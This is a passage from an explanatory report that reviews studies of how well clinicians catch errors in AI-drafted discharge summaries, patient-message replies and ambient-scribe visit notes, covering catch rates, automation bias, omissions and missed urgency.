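Physicians who know the case are good at removing events that never happened. Five of six deleted the splint in Seoul, and clinicians removed 82% of unsupported additions in the children's department. The Seoul physicians had written a note on the same case earlier that day, and the children's clinicians had presumably treated the child, so both groups could compare the draft with what they remembered. The New York residents had only read about the case for ten minutes, and invented details remained in their texts more often than in edited physicians' summaries. The studies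 used different models and measures, so they don't prove that familiarity makes the difference, but they give a reason to have the treating physician check the draft rather than any colleague who is free.

Physicians are much worse at noticing a distorted version of something true. The wrong expansions and the events in the wrong order are both examples. Every element of such a sentence comes from the record, so the sentence feels familiar even though it misstates what the record says. Someone reading quickly checks only that the subject is right.

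How well editors repair omissions is unknown, because none of these studies counted repairs. The signs are not encouraging, since completeness fell after editing in Seoul and the residents in New York cut twice as much from the machine's drafts as they added. The lack of a repair count is the largest gap in the evidence, because omissions were the most common kind of error in both GPT-4's emergency summaries and the Seoul drafts.

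The mix of errors therefore matters as much as their number. Suppose a better model made only four unsupported additions in the children's department instead of 22, but still got 22 abbreviations wrong. If clinicians caught each type of error at the same rate as now, they would correct about nine of the 26 errors, or 36%, instead of 55%. The final texts would contain fewer errors, but clinicians would be responsible for a smaller share of the improvement despite being just as careful.

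Changes to the software could also leave clinicians fewer wrongly expanded abbreviations to catch. A hospital could give the model a list of its own abbreviations, or have it expand abbreviations only in the version for the family and leave them as they are in the version for other doctors. Either change would probably prevent more errors than asking clinicians to read more carefully, because they edited most of the drafts and still missed nearly three quarters of the wrong expansions.

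### Links from the draft to the source notes

After their study, Small and colleagues worked with Epic, which makes the record system, to change the tool. The draft now links statements to the clinical notes they come from, so physicians can check them quickly. Newer models can also process much longer records, which removes the need for summaries of summaries and probably prevents many of the errors in the order of events.

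Without the links, a resident who doubts that a patient started antibiotics on the second day would have to search through a week of notes, and with three minutes she will usually leave the sentence unchanged. Romeo and Conti found in their review that automation bias grew when an output took more work to check, which suggests that making checks easier should reduce it.

How much links to the source notes help will depend on the kind of error. An invention should be the easiest to expose, because its link will be missing or lead to a note about something else, which a physician who opens it will see. If the model has expanded an abbreviation wrongly, the link leads to the correct line, and a reader who finds "NAD" there may be satisfied that the sentence has a source. An omission has no sentence to attach a link to. Links therefore help most with the errors that editors already catch best,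 and least with the ones they miss. To help with omissions, the software would have to list the abnormal results, new drugs and consultations in the record that the draft doesn't mention.

Physicians also have to open the links. Checking 20 linked statements at five seconds each would take 100 seconds, more than half the time the residents had and three times what the physicians in Seoul typically spent on an entire note. Most people would check a few and trust the rest. They might trust those more than they would without links, because a text full of references looks as if someone has verified it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had accurate gauges in front of them the whole time and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

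Small and colleagues added the links but did not report testing them. In a simple test, physicians would edit the same drafts with and without links, and graders would count the remaining errors of each kind and the number of links the physicians opened.

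## Replies to patients' messages

When a machine drafts a reply to a patient's message, the clinician who sends it is the last person who can be expected to catch an error. The reply goes straight to the patient, who wrote because she did not know the answer. By contrast, another clinician usually reads a discharge summary and may notice an error in it.

In the United States, patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website or app connected to their health record. They ask about symptoms, test results, prescriptions and forms. In 2023, hospitals began testing language models that draft the replies, and by 2025 more than 100 health systems were using them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

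### From the patient's message to the draft

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system at Stanford drafted replies. When a message arrived, GPT-3.5 sorted it into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. Each category had its own prompt, which combined the message with the note from the patient's last clinic visit and a few items from the record, such as age and allergies. GPT-4 then drafted a reply from this material, without the rest of the record.

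Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* that a similar system in San Diego took about a minute per draft. If no draft was ready after four minutes, the physician got the message without one.

The clinician sees the draft with the patient's message and two buttons. "Start with draft" puts the text into the reply box, where she can edit it or send it unchanged. "Start blank reply" gives her an empty box. She can also use her usual reply screen, as NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* notes. For each message, she chooses between reviewing the draft and writing unaided, though she may already have read the draft before choosing.

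In San Diego, replies that began as machine-written drafts included a statement that software had generated part of the message and that the named physician had "reviewed and edited" it. The system added this statement by default, so it presumably also appeared on replies the physician had not edited.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, used a simulation to test how well physicians check AI-drafted replies. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area worked through 18 patient messages with drafted replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained planted errors.

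One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, which could lead a patient to look up or ask for the wrong drug. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, so the patient might skip a dose or get it at the wrong time. The other two errors could be fatal. One draft failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot, which can travel to the lungs, as urgent. The other gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a condition in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, often causing vomiting.

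According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately correct any given one of the four errors, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four.

Under full automation, all 80 faulty replies (four for each physician) would have gone to patients. The physicians stopped about 27 and sent about 53. That gain would have been cancelled out only if they had introduced equally serious errors into about one in ten of their other 280 replies, which seems unlikely. So human control was better than none here, but it gave weak protection to patients such as a child who needed insulin.

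Seven to nine of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and 13 to 15 sent it with the error still in it, so between four and eight must have edited the draft without correcting the error.

The two dangerous drafts suggest that easy access to the source does not solve the problem. Information omitted from a discharge summary may be hard to find in a week of notes, but here the evidence was in a patient's message that the physicians had to read anyway. Only five of the 20 physicians dealt with the possible ketoacidosis. A physician who reads "stomach virus" after a message about vomiting may decide that the explanation fits and not consider other causes.

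According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues' explanations include automation bias, confirmation bias and workload. They also suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. The results fit all of these explanations, but they also fit a simpler one, that some physicians would have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach virus even without a draft. To rule that out, a study would need a second group of physicians answering the same messages without drafts.

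It is also unclear whether physicians would catch a larger or smaller share of errors in a clinic. They might catch more because they know many of their patients and are answerable for what happens to them. But more than one in five drafts in the simulation had a planted error, and if errors are rarer in real inboxes, physicians may be less ready to notice them.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% considered them safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. Since only one physician had caught every error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had just sent a patient a faulty reply. Their answers were understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound and a physician who misses an error has no reason to trust the tool less. High trust is therefore no evidence that a tool is safe, since people who overlook its errors will trust it too.

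### What GPT-4's drafts would have done unedited

Biro and colleagues chose how many drafts would be faulty, so their study can't show how often a model makes dangerous errors by itself. Chen, Guevara and colleagues estimate this in *The effect of using a large language model* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2024). In 2023 they had GPT-4 invent 100 patients with cancer, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited the cases for realism. GPT-4 then drafted replies. Six radiation oncologists in Boston each answered 26 of the questions unaided and then edited the drafts for the same 26.

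The oncologists also rated the drafts for harm, and saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts had the medical facts right but misjudged how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear to the patient. Biro's blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts had the same fault.

Because there were so few harmful ratings, the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%. Patients in cancer treatment are sicker than most people who write to a clinic, so the rate should be lower for an ordinary inbox full of refill requests. A current model may well do better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but these figures can't show by how much.

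The edited replies were much more like the machine's drafts than like the replies the oncologists wrote unaided. The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. By this measure, the edited replies differed clearly from the unaided ones (p < 0.0001) but not detectably from the drafts (p = 0.81).

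Oncologists writing unaided more often told the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or said what they themselves would do next, whereas the drafts more often explained the condition, suggested self-care and described what to do if things got worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to express their own, even though the oncologists had already answered the same question unaided.

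Editing drafts also made the oncologists' replies agree more with each other, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patients may benefit from more consistent advice, but if a draft underestimates an emergency, several doctors will make the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues report harm ratings only for the drafts, so their study gives no catch rate. If the oncologists had caught a third of the dangerous drafts, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did, the share of replies with a risk of severe harm would have fallen from about seven in 100 to just under five. This estimate combines two simulations with different doctors and different errors, so it is only a rough guide.

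Doctors who write without a draft also send harmful replies. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, eye doctors' unaided answers received 14 harmful ratings, while their answers based on an editable draft received seven. The unaided answers were about a quarter as long. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, clinicians likewise rated replies written with GPT's help as safer than replies written without it, although they agreed only moderately about what was safe. Physicians' low rate of catching errors in drafts is therefore a better argument for not relying on their check alone than for going back to unaided replies.

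### Clinicians refuse most drafts

In the simulations, participants worked on drafts the researchers gave them, and the eye doctors left about three quarters of theirs unedited. When answering real patients, clinicians can ignore the drafts, and they usually do.

Stanford offered drafts to 162 clinicians for five weeks in the summer of 2023. The average clinician used 20% of the drafts available for their replies. Clinicians with few messages used a larger share, so together the clinicians used only about 14% of the 9,621 available drafts. Pharmacists in primary care used 44% of theirs, while the physicians and other senior practitioners there used 15%.

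The rate was almost the same in New York, where *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) audited the logs of 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the health system improved its prompts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that adoption was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

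One San Diego example shows this kind of control working well. A patient who was losing weight on a prescription drug wrote that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose. The draft reply contained an offer to prescribe that dose and a recommendation to make an appointment first. The physician kept the draft's friendly remarks about the holiday weekend and the weight loss but deleted the offer. She told the patient that the dose was fairly high, mentioned the risk of side effects and asked what the patient thought.

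### Is refusal a safeguard?

Clinicians' choice of which drafts to use is, in one respect, a very strong check on errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* reports that an automated checker found 1,025 errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford. The 132 drafts that clinicians used contained 36 of those errors. If Stanford had sent every draft unread, patients would have received 28 times as many of the machine's errors, even before counting the ones that clinicians removed by editing. Editing did not reduce errors by nearly as much in any of the studies discussed so far.

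But most of the reduction comes from clinicians using so few drafts. They wrote the other replies themselves, and nobody counted the errors in those. Leaving a draft unused spares patients the machine's errors but exposes them to human ones, and Sharma's harm ratings suggest that this is not always better for them.

The used drafts did have fewer errors per draft, so clinicians were also choosing the better ones. They were best at avoiding faults that a reader sees at a glance. Incomplete answers were 8 percentage points less common in the used drafts than in the discarded ones, and a cold tone, the wrong patient's data and the wrong name in the greeting were also less common. Missed urgency was slightly more common in the used drafts. That difference would mean little by itself, but most of the physicians in Biro's study missed this error, and it was the reason most of the harmful drafts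 in Chen's study were harmful.

The checker may also have undercounted the errors in the drafts that were used. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, while the checker flagged 36. It identified 58% of the individual errors the physician recorded. If the errors it misses are mainly subtle mistakes of medical judgment, they are also the ones a busy clinician is most likely to miss.

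Clinicians often reject drafts for reasons unrelated to safety, such as sounding robotic. If such a rejection prevents a dangerous error, it does so by luck. In the comments that Garcia and colleagues collected at Stanford, there were 14 complaints about tone, eight about length and five about accuracy. In New York, physicians preferred short drafts and support staff preferred warm ones.

This makes refusal a fragile safeguard. Hospitals pay for drafts hoping clinicians will use them, and they can increase use by making the drafts shorter and friendlier without making them safer. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) gives slight evidence of this. On 51 messages, clinicians rated drafts from two hospital-run models higher than drafts from Epic's own system and expected to edit them less. The advantage was largest for completeness and empathy and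 smaller for correctness. Greater completeness and a warmer tone both make a draft more tempting to use, but only completeness could also prevent some dangerous omissions.

Rejecting a draft does not undo the effect of reading it. A physician who reads "stomach virus" in a draft and then starts a blank reply still has that diagnosis in mind. None of the pilots measured whether replies written from scratch differ when the physician has read a draft first.

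### The time that checking takes

Drafts that nobody uses still take time to read. In San Diego, 52 physicians volunteered for the pilot and 70 colleagues served as controls. With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8% and replies became 17.9% longer, while writing time did not change significantly. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received an answer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading the draft as well as the message adds 135% to the reading time.

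Stanford's clinicians saved no measurable time, but their reported mental load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and they reported less exhaustion. Fewer than half of them completed both surveys, and novelty may have improved their ratings. Still, editing may well be less tiring than writing, even if it is no quicker.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, almost all the time saved came from answers in which the doctor left the draft unchanged. Eye doctors took an average of 52 seconds to write an answer without a draft and 28 seconds with an editable one. The answers they edited took 50 seconds, so the ones they left alone must have taken about 21 seconds each, enough time to read 60 words once and move on.

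Some of the edits were worth the time. Doctors corrected GPT-4o's statements that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye and that patients should fast for six hours, when two are enough under local anaesthetic. Their edits also introduced informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar and punctuation into nine answers, but these were harmless. A hospital that judges a drafting tool by the minutes it saves rewards doctors for skipping edits like the one about the needle.

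### How much of a draft a clinician would keep

The largest study of editing effort is *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth paper presented in July at the ACL conference on language technology. It used about 144,000 real conversations as training data. The tests used three sets of 100 to 300 messages, and no clinician edited any of the drafts. The study is therefore more limited than Shryock's account of it suggests. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that the study covered 146,000 conversations and found that drafts often create more editing work than they save.

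Instead, the researchers compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. A small language model went through the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. This gave two shares. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains, and precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would not have to delete. Their harmonic mean is the score:

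edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A score of 1 would mean that the draft needs no changes. Seegmiller and colleagues read a score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing, on the assumption that adding and deleting text take equal effort. (Deleting a sentence usually takes less effort than composing one, so the percentage is only approximate.)

| Draft for 100 partly synthetic messages | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
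|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, plain prompt | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt listing typical themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply (40 of the messages only) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The best draft contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, but four fifths of its text was unnecessary. On 300 real messages, the team tested only small models that a hospital can run itself. These scored at most 0.14 on average, even after training on Dartmouth's own replies.

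The last row of the table shows that a colleague's reply would have saved a clinician no more work than the best machine draft, because clinicians answer the same message very differently. A low score in the other rows therefore doesn't mean that a draft is wrong, and it can't be used to estimate errors. Clinicians would probably refuse many of each other's drafts too, which helps explain why they refuse so many of the machine's.

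Models usually answer a patient's message where a clinician would often ask a question first, and this difference matters for safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for models with a plain prompt. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. For a vomiting child, the right reply might begin by asking how much the child is drinking and urinating. A physician reviewing a complete and friendly answer has to notice that these questions should have come first.

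Training can change this. After the researchers trained small models to prefer replies that covered the themes clinicians use, the models asked about symptoms in 29% of replies and about medicines in 20%. These percentages don't measure whether the models asked the right questions.

### Patients' trust in the replies

Patients seem to like machine-written replies, but slightly less when they know a machine wrote them. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) received survey responses from 1,455 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system. Respondents were more satisfied with replies written by AI than with replies written by people, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. The AI's replies were longer and more detailed, and seemed more empathetic, according to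 *AI-Written Doctor's Notes?*.

Survey respondents were about 0.1 points less satisfied when told that the author was an AI than when told it was a human. More than 75% were satisfied in either case, and the seriousness of the topic made no difference. Telling them nothing had about the same effect as naming a human author. According to HealthExec's *To tell or not to tell*, Cavalier and colleagues think that people may assume a human wrote the message unless told otherwise. If so, a hospital that doesn't disclose AI authorship benefits from a false belief, but disclosing it would lower satisfaction only slightly.

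*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found the same pattern for trust in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted AI-written health information more than information from human professionals, whatever the label said, but they also trusted information more when it was labelled as human rather than AI. The texts were general health information, not replies from the reader's own doctor. Direct evidence on drafted replies is scarce. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a November 2026 comment on a review of the field, points out that none of the reviewed studies had measured patients' trust directly.

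Satisfaction with a reply is a poor measure of its safety. The parent of a child with ketoacidosis might be pleased with a kind, thorough message that blames a stomach virus for the symptoms, and so decide not to go to the emergency department.

Patients also want a clinician to check the machine's work. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed 313 patients in an urban health system for people with low incomes or little insurance. Of these patients, 82% stressed oversight by clinicians and 92% stressed transparency. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, found that information about professional oversight was among the information that most increased trust in medical AI.

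San Diego's standard line gives patients that assurance by saying that a named physician has reviewed and edited the message. In Biro's simulation, such a line would have been false for the 35% to 45% of faulty drafts that physicians did not edit, and it would have appeared on many edited replies that still contained the error. Record software can detect whether the text changed before it was sent, so a hospital could at least drop the word "edited" when it had not. It would be more useful to add a sentence telling every patient which symptoms should not wait for a reply, since both the drafts and the physicians most often misjudged urgency.

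## Visit notes written by ambient scribes

An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the visit note from it. The physician usually has only her memory to check the draft against, sometimes hours after the patient has left, whereas a physician checking a drafted reply to a patient's message can still see the message on her screen. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs), Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI in primary care*, found that 14% used such software and another 39% planned to adopt it soon.

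### From the conversation to the signed note

An ambient scribe first records the visit, and the microphone misses a rash that nobody describes, a nod, or an answer that the patient mumbles. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes in *One note in three*. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

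Ambient scribes can also copy an interpreter's mistakes into the visit note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe's notes contained 11 of them and the other's contained 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient reached the notes far more often (80% and 100%) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician (30% and 20%), presumably because the recording also contained the clinician's own words. The physician is unlikely to catch mistakes in interpreting the patient, since she relied on the same interpreter.

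Next, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. Cardiologists at a Dutch-language clinic report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that their scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into *plantenzorg* (plant care), and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". A cardiologist would reject a note with either of these errors. But one of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine, which is harder to catch because both are plausible treatments for itchy skin.

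A language model then writes the note by selecting what matters, putting it under headings and turning talk into statements of fact. Many of the errors Fox and colleagues found probably arose at this step. Notes recorded an ECG that the patient still had to book as performed that day, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. On one telephone call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash under "physical examination".

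In another consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately withdrew the suggestion, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the three scribes recorded the splint as part of the patient's care. One note read "Thumb spica applied". That scribe had received a written transcript that included the correction, not audio, so mishearing can't explain the error.

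We can't tell from one consultation how often scribes make this mistake, but it shows why a physician might miss it. In Seoul, a draft discharge note mentioned a splint that nobody had applied, and five of six physicians deleted the mention. Here, though, the clinician had said "thumb spica" aloud, so the words would look familiar when she read the note.

Her signature is the last step before the note enters the record, where any remaining error can spread. Sorin and Klang point out in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026) that people copy signed notes, and that other software summarises them, assigns codes to them and uses them as input. A later reader who finds the splint in three documents may take that as confirmation, although all three come from the same sentence.

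### One note in three, or nearly all of them

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes in June and August 2026 and collected 565 unedited notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Fifty-seven were British recordings of clinicians with actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

Counting the errors took three stages. First, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checked every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for any other kind. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Next, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each read the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 findings. Grouping the duplicates gave about 265 distinct errors.

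By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Some of the errors were invented names, sexes and dates. The scribes had no access to the patient record, and a hospital's system might have supplied the correct details. Excluding these invented details, the figure falls to 24.8%. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One note, for example, gave the maximum dose of paracetamol as half what the clinician had said.

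The researchers then rechecked a fifth of the notes with a more lenient instruction. They told Claude Opus 5 to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

| Who checked the proposed errors | Errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
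| Both, with a third model for disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same in every row. A supplier could therefore report errors in about a quarter of its notes while a critic reported errors in nearly all of them, and both could be right by their own standard.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing how the models had classified them. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, but also judged all 13 rejected ones to be genuine. This suggests that the strict count is too low. Clinicians may also tend to agree when shown a possible error, and Fox and colleagues accept that their test can't separate the two explanations.

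The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. They ran the full check only once, had no human-written notes for comparison, and don't know how many errors all 12 searches missed. They also work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, although they used none of its products in the study and published their method. The main gap on human control is that nobody signed the notes, so there was no physician review before signing.

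In Canada, Ontario's auditor general examined tests of scribes that the provincial government had recommended, using two simulated conversations. The scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

### Inventions and omissions per sentence

Many papers on scribes quote rates of about 1.5% for hallucinations and 3.5% for omissions. Both figures come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The senior author, Dominic Pimenta, and most of his co-authors worked at Tortus, a company that makes a scribe.

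According to Fox and colleagues' summary of the study, the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. Transcripts are much longer than notes, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. If a visit contains 200 spoken sentences and the note has 30, these rates imply about seven omissions and less than half a hallucination on average. Omissions would then outnumber hallucinations by about 16 to one, instead of the just over two to one that the percentages alone suggest.

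Most of those seven omissions may not matter, but a physician would have to remember a lot to find the one that does.

### Scribes compared with people

Human notes contain errors too, so a hospital choosing between a scribe and unaided writing needs to know which produces more errors. The largest comparison of products comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. Reddy and colleagues, who published it in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026, had 11 scribes and 18 people write notes on five standardised primary care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to Fox and colleagues, the scribes' notes scored lower than the human ones in every category.

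The raters used a version of the PDQI-9, a scale for the quality of clinical notes that can be very unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes hardly correlated (r = 0.07). But random disagreement between raters would not by itself explain why the human-written notes scored higher in every category. A more serious concern is that five prepared cases may not reflect a normal working day, since someone writing a note for a test may take more care than a physician with a full waiting room.

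Users have a better opinion of the software. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 55% of the 141 GPs who used a scribe rated its notes as better than their standard ones. They write their standard notes under pressure, so this may be the fairer comparison, but they also chose to use the product, and nobody checked their judgment. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) concludes that it is still unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do.

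### What physicians do before they sign

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), these physicians assessed 356 drafts from their own visits and rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 5, assuming nobody corrected it.

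| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. The rest make up the paper's best-known figure, that 94.7% of notes were free of significant errors. That figure describes the machine's drafts, so it can't be evidence that physicians' review works.

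The share of drafts with serious errors also depends on which errors count as serious. Physicians rated 36 errors a 3, including a false statement that a patient was taking methadone and an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, which contradicted the treatment plan. If each of these errors was in a different draft and none of those drafts had a worse error, about 15% of the drafts had an error at least that serious.

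The software's supplier measured editing in 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

Physicians left one note in seven untouched. Those notes may all have been sound, since physicians had no quality concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. But if the untouched notes were as likely as the others to contain a serious error, about eight of the 143 went into the record with one. Taylor and colleagues could not tell, because they did not compare the signed notes with the drafts' known errors. Physicians must also have edited many drafts they would have considered free of error, probably for style or to add information.

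*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial of two scribes, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX. It assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of the scribes or to a control group. Burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Physicians reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, mostly omissions and wrong pronouns. There was one mild safety incident.

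The physicians used the scribes for more than 48,000 visits, but the researchers learned about these inaccuracies from a survey. A physician can report only the errors she notices. If she became less attentive, she would report fewer, and the software would appear to have improved. The same limit applies to the British survey, in which 32% of users reported errors often or always, and to *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), in which clinicians described wrong immunisations and invented examination findings. Such reports show what kinds of mistakes occur, but not how many go unnoticed.

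### The missing catch rate

To find out how many errors physicians catch, researchers need the recording, the draft and the signed note from the same visit. They can then list the errors in the draft and check which remain in the signed note. No published study of ambient scribes appears to have done this, and Fox and colleagues call such a comparison the obvious next step. Jeong and colleagues compared edited notes with the model's input, but they were looking for unsupported statements in the physicians' changes, not for corrected errors.

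*For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites Zhou and colleagues' results on dictated notes as evidence for the value of human review. But transcriptionists had removed most of the errors from those notes before the physicians saw them, and physicians using ambient scribes don't get that help.

Clinicians may catch only a small share of the errors in AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 study by a scribe company in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI's notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. But the reviewer probably made some mistakes, and the clinicians were assessing notes for a study rather than signing notes on their own patients.

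Even a low catch rate could make review worthwhile. The strict count by Fox and colleagues comes to about 47 errors per 100 notes. If physicians caught a third of them, as they did with the planted errors in drafted replies to patients, review would remove about 16. It would therefore improve the notes unless physicians introduced an equally serious error in roughly one note in six.

That seems a lot, but it is not impossible, since Jeong and colleagues found unsupported changes in more than 45% of edited notes. If a third of those changes were real mistakes, physicians would introduce almost as many errors as they removed. More likely, most of the changes were true. If so, human control does more good than harm here, and also repairs omissions that a count based on the transcript cannot include.

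The review takes time, though. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At 20 patients a day, that is an hour and a half of editing, and a physician who adopted the software to save time has a strong incentive to read faster.

### Checking for omissions from memory

If the draft leaves out that the patient mentioned losing weight, the physician has to remember the remark to notice that it is missing. To catch a made-up statement, she only has to recognise that something on the page is wrong, which most people find much easier than remembering something unprompted.

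The draft may make recall harder still. It is already in order, with every heading filled, so a physician who follows it reviews the visit as the software summarised it. If she started from a blank page, she would have to recall the visit herself and might remember the weight loss. Nobody seems to have tested this with scribes, but as a simple precaution, physicians could jot down the three or four most important points before opening the draft.

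Delay adds to the problem, because the UC Davis physicians assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. The survey defined an omission as something the physician would have included if she had written the note herself. She would not have counted a detail she had forgotten by then, so the true share of drafts with an omission could well be higher than 18%. The omissions that physicians did notice included a CT scan they had discussed, which they rated 5 for potential harm, and a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, which they rated 4.

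Software is also poor at detecting omissions. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues summarise, language models compared notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting missing content. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes, but it produces only a score. Another version names the missing fact, which a physician could use as a prompt, but it caught only 24.6% of notes with an omission. The physician would get no prompt for about three quarters of these notes.

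### When the recording is gone

All of these checks need a recording or at least a transcript. If a hospital deletes both once the physician has signed, she can't check a dose she later doubts, and no auditor can work out how many errors she caught. The hospital can still count the words she changed, but that is a poor measure of how many errors she caught.

The lack of a recording also disadvantages patients. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, that the AI-generated notes did not match what they remembered or had meant to say. A recording could show who was right. Without one, people will usually believe the official record over the patient's memory.

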